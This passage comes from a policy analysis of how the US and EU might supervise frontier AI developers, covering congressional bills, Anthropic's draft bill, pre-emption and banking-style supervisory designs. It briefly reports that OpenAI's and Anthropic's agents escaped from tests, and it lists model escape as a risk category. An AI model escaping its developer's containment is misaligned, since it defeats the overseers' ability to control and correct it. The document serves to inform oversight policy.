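Applicants in a normal licensing system know which products need a licence, what they must prove and how to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but has not published it, and Conner says it is still unclear which models it covers and who may read it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials treat two similar models alike. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions.

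Secrecy also makes it harder to rule out favouritism. The administration had been in dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of its models, so some people suspected that the June action was partly punishment. Nobody has proved this, and the restrictions on OpenAI suggest that officials had wider concerns, but published criteria and written reasons would let a court examine the suspicion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but calls this system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc".

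The US has so far acted faster than the EU. The federal government removed two models from the market within days, while the European Commission had not opened a formal case against a model provider four months after its powers began. But the Commission works under a published law and must hear a company before fining it.

### The bills before Congress

Several bills would give federal oversight a proper legal basis. They differ on who would supervise developers and on pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law.

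Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" under the draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* confirms that the draft kept many of those laws' provisions but changed the penalties and the definition of a critical safety incident.

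The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, narrowed the pre-emption to three functions. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. The bill would also give the government power to act in an emergency.

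By December, Trahan had revised the bill again. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares her new version with the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before every release of an advanced model, which would in effect put the administration's current practice into law.

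In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the draft would override state AI laws and that the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

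| Proposal | Who would supervise | Power to block a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act and revised FRONTIER Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes, and every release needs approval | Stronger state laws survive |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Still in dispute | Yes, subject to court challenge | Overridden |
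| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Only for an imminent, very serious risk | Partly overridden |

Schatz and another Democratic senator, Mark Warner, have proposed a separate AI Safety Board. Warner has also introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require secure testing of advanced models before deployment (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). Safety incident reporting under that bill would be voluntary, making it a poor substitute for California's mandatory system. Schatz's GUARDRAILS Act, by contrast, would protect states' freedom to regulate. In an interview with Grube (2026) for *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, Schatz urged Congress to act before something "horrifying" happens.

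### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

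Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That condition prevents the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

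The figures for deaths and damage resemble those in SB 53, but SB 53 uses them to define the risks a developer must assess, while under Anthropic's draft the government must prove that these thresholds are met before it can act. The risk must also be "imminent", and a model that helps someone develop a weapon over many months may not pose an imminent risk on any particular day. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

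Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put ideas the company had long advocated into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and did not include everything the company wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic also accepted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

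### The argument over pre-emption

Supporters of pre-emption point out that developers build a model in one state and sell it in all fifty. Obernolte and Trahan made this point in an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and objected to protections that depend on a person's postcode. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) says that experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork of rules to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". The December order made a similar argument on behalf of start-ups.

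That argument is stronger for AI products than for frontier models. A small company that sells hiring software may struggle with different rules on discrimination in Colorado, Illinois and New York. But the strictest duties in SB 53 apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and in mid-2026 the frontier safety laws at issue came from three states and had much in common. For a company like OpenAI, the cost of complying with three similar laws is small. It could grow if many more states pass their own versions, or if states interpret the same words differently.

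Opponents of pre-emption worry about losing the only binding safety rules. In September a coalition of campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (ARI (2026)). They wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Some conservatives also object to pre-emption. The Texas Republican Chip Roy called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock thought the Great American AI Act was the best federal framework proposed up to then, but that its pre-emption would make it do more harm than good.

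The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Moving supervision from the states to a federal regulator centralises it, whereas blocking state laws without creating such a regulator removes it. William Fry treats the December order as centralisation and compares it with the EU's AI Act. In the firm's view, the Act sets minimum requirements for member states, while the order sets a maximum for American states. This slightly overstates the contrast, since the AI Act also limits what member states can add. But the EU created a supervisor and binding duties when it restricted national rules, and the December order created neither.

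A federal law that replaces state laws with a federal system can leave a gap in which the state laws are gone and the federal system does not yet work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that pre-emption takes effect quickly, while a regulator needs years to hire staff and develop tests. The EU had a milder version of this problem in the year before the Commission could enforce its rules, when OpenAI left an incident unreported. An American developer in the same position might have no duty to report at all.

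Congress could avoid the gap by delaying pre-emption until the federal regulator is operating. The three-year limit in the Great American AI Act is a weaker safeguard, because a new agency could spend most of that time getting started. California's SB 53 already allows for an orderly transfer by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services accept reports made under an equivalent federal law.

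A gap between state and federal reporting duties would also affect other countries. California can now demand a report when an agent escapes from a test in the state, even if the developer never intends to sell the model. If that duty ended before a federal one replaced it, the European Commission might be the only supervisor asking about such escapes.

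## Designs for supervising frontier developers, tested against the record

If Congress creates a federal AI regulator, it will have to decide how closely to follow each company, and other governments will have to decide how to work with the regulator. The European Union faces the same questions about its AI Office. Most proposals borrow from finance, though from different parts of it.

### Supervisors with discretion

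Wills proposes that legislators prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials would read the developer's regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results, ask for more information about anything that worried them, and sometimes sit in on internal meetings. At first they would mainly spread good safety practices among developers. If they later found serious risks, they could delay a release, demand changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's licence. They could also stagger a release so that hospitals, for example, had time to prepare for a new capability before everyone else got it.

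Wills accepts that officials might use this discretion arbitrarily, and critics say the same about Washington's unpublished rules for new models. In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he therefore supports supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, the goal justifies the risk of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal.

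A more intensive version of the idea gives each developer a permanent team of supervisors. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15–20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. An AI team would receive frequent reports, perhaps with automatic data from the developer's own monitoring systems, and meet the company's staff regularly. It would occasionally examine one subject in depth, for example by repeating a surprising safety test. The team could work from its own offices, as British bank supervisors mostly do, rather than being stationed on site like the American nuclear regulator's inspectors at power plants.

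At the Federal Reserve's staffing levels, teams for the five top developers would need 75–100 people, while the AI Office's compliance and safety teams have 72 for all providers. Governments could afford a dedicated team for each frontier developer only because there are few of them. Bank supervisors learned from the 2008 crisis that teams watching one firm each can overlook dangers that arise between firms, so they now examine the same subject at many firms at once. An AI supervisor could do the same for how developers contain agents during testing.

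### Companies or models

A supervisor also has to know which developers it covers. California's SB 53 starts from the number of computing operations used to train a model, as did the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this number is a poor and worsening guide to danger. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gives better answers the longer it works on a question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the vetoed bill's threshold.

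The number is also hard to define. Officials would have to decide whether to count the computing power a developer used to generate artificial training data, repeat a failed training run or run an older model that helped design the new one. If two American states decided differently, a model could be covered by one state's law but not the other's.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies instead of models, using a test such as yearly spending on AI research and development. Suppose the threshold is $1 billion and Orrin, the hypothetical American developer, spends $4 billion a year. The spending test covers the whole company, including models it uses only internally and its protection against theft. If Orrin trains a small but very capable model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a test set at 10²⁶ operations would miss that model. The spending test also leaves out a university that cheaply trains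 a large model in 2030, when that model is far behind the frontier.

But a spending test would miss a small company that cheaply copied a leading model or removed the safeguards from an open-weight one. Toner and Fist, reporting on an early series of workshops, suggest combining computing power with other criteria, such as test results, cost or the number of users. They warn that companies would try to evade any single threshold, just as people split up their payments to avoid the American rule on reporting transactions above $10,000. The ECB already uses several criteria and can take over supervision of a smaller bank that meets none of them. An AI supervisor would probably need a similar power and a duty to publish its reasons each time it used it.

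### Private overseers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to oversee developers. A developer that chose to join one and showed that it met a heightened standard of care would be protected from negligence and similar lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Government officials would mainly oversee these bodies and would deal with developers much less.

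Competition would let overseers try different methods while nobody yet knows which work best. It would also let developers shop for a lenient overseer, and the study of American banks that paid higher fees and got easier treatment suggests that some developers would succeed. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against overseers competing on leniency, but officials would have to recognize when an overseer was too lenient, which takes much of the same expertise as supervising developers directly.

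Some of the companies want a single body. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three are developing an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American brokers. Although FINRA is called self-regulatory, most brokers have to join it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a public regulator, supervises it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the White House accord lets developers define the scope of their own oversight. An AI version of FINRA would have the same weakness if companies could leave whenever they disliked a rule.

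### Joint teams and colleges of supervisors

Under the banking model, a joint team of central and national staff would supervise Orrin. The AI Office might provide the coordinator, Germany a security specialist, France a machine-learning engineer and Ireland an official who knows Orrin's European office. They would share one file and one annual plan, and the Commission would take the formal decisions.

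National bank supervisors bring knowledge of their local market to a joint team. National AI authorities would mainly bring skills the Office finds hard to hire. The incentive problem in Carletti and colleagues' model would probably also be milder in AI, because most member states have no frontier developer to protect. But a national authority with two good AI engineers will be reluctant to lend one to Brussels.

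Another arrangement, a college of supervisors, takes into account that most developers are American. The home supervisor leads the work and chairs the college, and host supervisors see the evidence and comment before the home supervisor decides. EU bank supervisors run such colleges for groups with subsidiaries in several countries, and have four months to agree on a group's capital. If they cannot agree, the home supervisor decides for the group and each host decides for the subsidiary on its territory. For Orrin, an American regulator would keep the file, and officials from the EU, the UK and Canada could read it.

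A supervisory college could give host states information they have no power to collect themselves, but only while the home state wants to share it. Belgian and Dutch supervisors had long cooperated over the bank Fortis, yet when it ran into trouble in 2008, the two governments broke it up along national lines. In AI, the US government has already acted alone, with its June 2026 order against two Anthropic models. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister and a former central banker, said the shutdown showed the danger of depending on a few powerful models, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

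### Networks and international bodies

National AI institutes already cooperate more loosely. In November 2024 the EU and nine countries, including the United States, the UK, Japan and Kenya, launched an international network of AI safety institutes. Its members have run the same tests on the same models in several languages and compared their results, and they later ran joint tests on agents. Such tests can show, for instance, that a safeguard that works in English fails in Swahili. The network shares methods and test results much more than developers' confidential files, and it cannot require companies to do anything.

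The United Nations has wider membership, but its work resembles supervision even less. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* describes their tasks as sharing good practice, making national rules more compatible, reporting on major incidents and giving scientific advice. They could help the 118 countries that took part in none of the main AI governance initiatives, according to a 2024 UN count.

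Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board with a more ambitious task. The idea goes back at least to the G7 summit in June 2026, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a forum for countries to set common standards. Hemmadi (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board (FSB). In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before their release and that he had discussed AI safety with G7 and G20 counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

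The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and promotes common policies (*FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models*, 2026), but it leaves the supervision of banks to its members. A technology board based on the FSB would agree on common tests and a standard form for incident reports, and perhaps review how well each member supervises. Governments could start this quickly. A board that tested unreleased models itself would need engineers, secure computers and access to American companies, and the US government could refuse that access.

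An FSB-style board would also have few supervisors to coordinate, whereas national banking supervisors existed before the FSB. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, warned that many jurisdictions lack effective procedures for the development and release of frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. He also wrote to G20 finance ministers in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (Roland 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*).

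American opposition is the larger obstacle. On 22 September, 20 countries including Canada called at the UN for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). When reporters asked Solomon the next day whether Canada was leading the effort to create the board, he pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's safety work (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). On 3 December he was still saying that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

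Political conditions may be changing. Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for global rules after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and that the open letter to EU leaders asks them to back Canada's board. But the president's party still holds the White House, and federal agencies would still decide what American developers may show to foreigners.

### Two weeks before release

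The differences between the designs are easier to see in a single case. On Monday 1 March, Orrin reports that its new model can break into well-defended company networks without human help, which its previous model could not do. It plans to release the model on 15 March with a filter that blocked 95% of such attempts in Orrin's own tests. The supervisor must decide whether the filter is good enough. The three versions below roughly follow the procedures of the GDPR, the Commission and the ECB, and assume that each supervisor has the power to delay a release.

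With a home-state lead, Orrin reports to the Irish authority. Its officials see the test results, and on 5 March they send the other authorities a draft decision that accepts the filter. The others have four weeks to object, until 2 April, when the model will have been on sale for 18 days. If one of them objects and the Irish authority does not accept the objection, the Board can take another two months to decide.

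Italy could use its emergency powers to ban the model in its own territory. Such a ban worked against ChatGPT in 2023, when the aim was to protect the data of people in Italy. It would do little here, because a criminal in another country could still use the model to attack an Italian hospital. If Italy asked the Board for an urgent decision on 5 March, the Board's deadline would be 19 March, four days after the release. The design is fast only if Ireland itself wants a delay and Orrin agrees to one, as Meta did in June 2024.

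If a central body is the sole supervisor, the AI Office receives the report and can compare Orrin's filter with those of its rivals. National authorities may hear little, which is already a complaint some of them have about the DMA. Officials who know Orrin mainly from documents need a few days to understand the tests, and may have to find outside experts. Then the Commission has to hear the company and clear the decision internally. A four-day delay like the one over Google's fine in September 2025 would take more than a quarter of the time available. The Commission can act quickly when there is a threat of harm, as TikTok suspended its rewards scheme two days after the Commission opened a case. But if the Commission misjudges the filter, no other authority has the evidence to correct it.

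A joint team that had followed Orrin for a year would probably know about the capability before 1 March from tests during training. It could repeat the most important test within days and ask Orrin to wait. If Orrin refused, the team would need a formal decision. The ECB's Governing Council normally has up to ten working days to object to a draft, and that wait alone could last until 15 March. The 48-hour emergency limit would leave enough time, because the team could finish its draft on 5 March, the supervisory board could vote on 9 March and the decision could take effect on 11 March.

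| Design | Who sees the test results | Who decides | Binding decision for all states | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-state lead | Irish authority, then the others through its draft | Irish authority, or the Board in a dispute | 19 March by the urgent route, 2 April or later by the normal one | Time for other authorities to object |
| Sole central body | AI Office | Commission | Possibly before 15 March, with no fixed deadline | Understanding the tests and clearing the decision |
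| Joint team | Central and national members of the team | Central board, with a possible veto above it | 11 March in an emergency, after 15 March otherwise | Two layers of approval |

All three versions assume that Orrin reports the capability. OpenAI did not send the Commission the required report on its May 2026 incident, and if Orrin also failed to report, officials in Dublin or Brussels might first hear of the problem after an attack. A joint team would have a better chance of finding out, but it would still depend on what Orrin showed it, because Orrin's laboratories are in California. An American supervisor could inspect the laboratories. If it shared its findings with a college on 1 March, host states would at least have the same two weeks to prepare.

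### Measures, licences and markets

Banks report their capital and bad loans in common formats, while AI developers have no agreed measure of risk. For this reason, Toner and Fist considered it premature to make particular safety tests compulsory. But bank figures were also hard to compare until supervisors imposed common definitions, as the ECB did for bad loans in 2014. Toner and Fist suggest that AI regulators first require developers to report the tests they already run, and later turn these into specific requirements. Meanwhile, a supervisor can check whether a company has a sound process for finding risks, which is also what the Federal Reserve checks first at banks.

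That reply is only partly convincing. Borrowers repay their loans or default, so a bank supervisor can eventually compare a bank's risk estimates with its losses. There is no comparable history of AI catastrophes, so an AI supervisor may never learn whether a developer's risk estimate was right or the developer was just lucky.

A bank can also lose its licence. The AI Act does not require a licence to develop a model, although the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. Wills's plan would require a licence. Control over access to a market can have much the same effect, as OpenAI found in Italy and Anthropic in the United States.

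The lack of milder pressure may matter more. The ECB rarely needs to threaten a bank's licence, because it can raise the bank's capital requirement instead. Staged release is probably the nearest equivalent for AI. If a supervisor let Orrin sell its model to a thousand vetted customers at first, and to more as the safeguards improved, each week of delay in improving them would cost Orrin revenue. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in roughly this way in June, but without published conditions for wider access.

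A host supervisor's threat to block a new model is weaker than a threat to block an app store. Gatekeepers do not want to lose the millions of European users they already have, whereas a developer can withhold a new model from Europe and keep selling the old one there. Europeans would then miss out on the new model's benefits, while criminals elsewhere could still use it against them. The threat still has some force because a developer that withholds a model loses customers to competitors, and business customers may not forgive a supplier that denies them its latest model.

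Host states would have more leverage if they acted together. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a meeting in Ottawa at which policy advisers called for "middle powers", potentially led by Canada, to shape rules for AI jointly. A developer would lose much more revenue by staying out of the EU, the UK, Canada and Japan than by staying out of one of them. The coalition would still need to agree on what to demand, and each member could gain by offering developers easier terms than the others.

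### Timing and secrecy

Some harm may occur before there is a product to regulate, as it did when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped from tests. Continuing supervision suits such incidents better than a product law, because a bank's supervisors examine its internal controls whether or not it is launching anything. Wills points out that the power to gather information would also let a supervisor discover capabilities that developers use internally and have not announced. However, only an American supervisor can fully use that power over a model that never leaves California.

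AI capabilities also change faster than regulators can finish their cases. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly, and he expects a given capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. The Commission's fastest DMA fines took 13 months. An attack that cost $1 million in computing time when such a case opened might cost less than $100,000 by the end, and several other developers might offer models capable of it. This is an argument against relying on fines, whoever imposes them. Provisional orders can work within days. A binding commitment about how a company contains all its agents stays useful after the company replaces the model that caused the trouble, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating companies.

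Secrecy is a harder problem than in banking, because a leaked AI file could show someone how to build a weapon. Wills warns that supervisors with access to developers' secrets would become targets for hackers. Under a home-state lead, a draft decision might go to more than two dozen authorities, any of which could have weak security. Officials can reduce the danger by examining models on the developer's premises without copying the weights. They can also share a finding without the method behind it. The Portuguese authority needs to know that Orrin's model can attack hospitals and how to defend them, but not which instructions make the model do it.

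### Several supervisors as insurance

An authority that receives only a conclusion cannot check it. This weakens one of the better arguments for having several supervisors, which is that one can catch another's mistake. Suppose each supervisor has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If three supervisors worked independently, the chance that all of them missed it would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if half of each supervisor's misses happen because the developer left the flaw out of a report on which all three rely, the chance that all three miss it is at least 10%. Extra supervisors help most if they run their own tests or talk to different people at the company.

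Having several supervisors can also make the opposite mistake, blocking a safe model, more likely. If each of three supervisors wrongly objects to 5% of safe models, their mistakes are independent, and any one of them can block a release, about 14% of safe models will be blocked. Governments could avoid most of these mistakes by letting several bodies test a model but only one block it. For example, the AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and an American regulator could each examine Orrin's filter, and the body with the power to delay the release would have to answer the others' objections in writing before 15 March.
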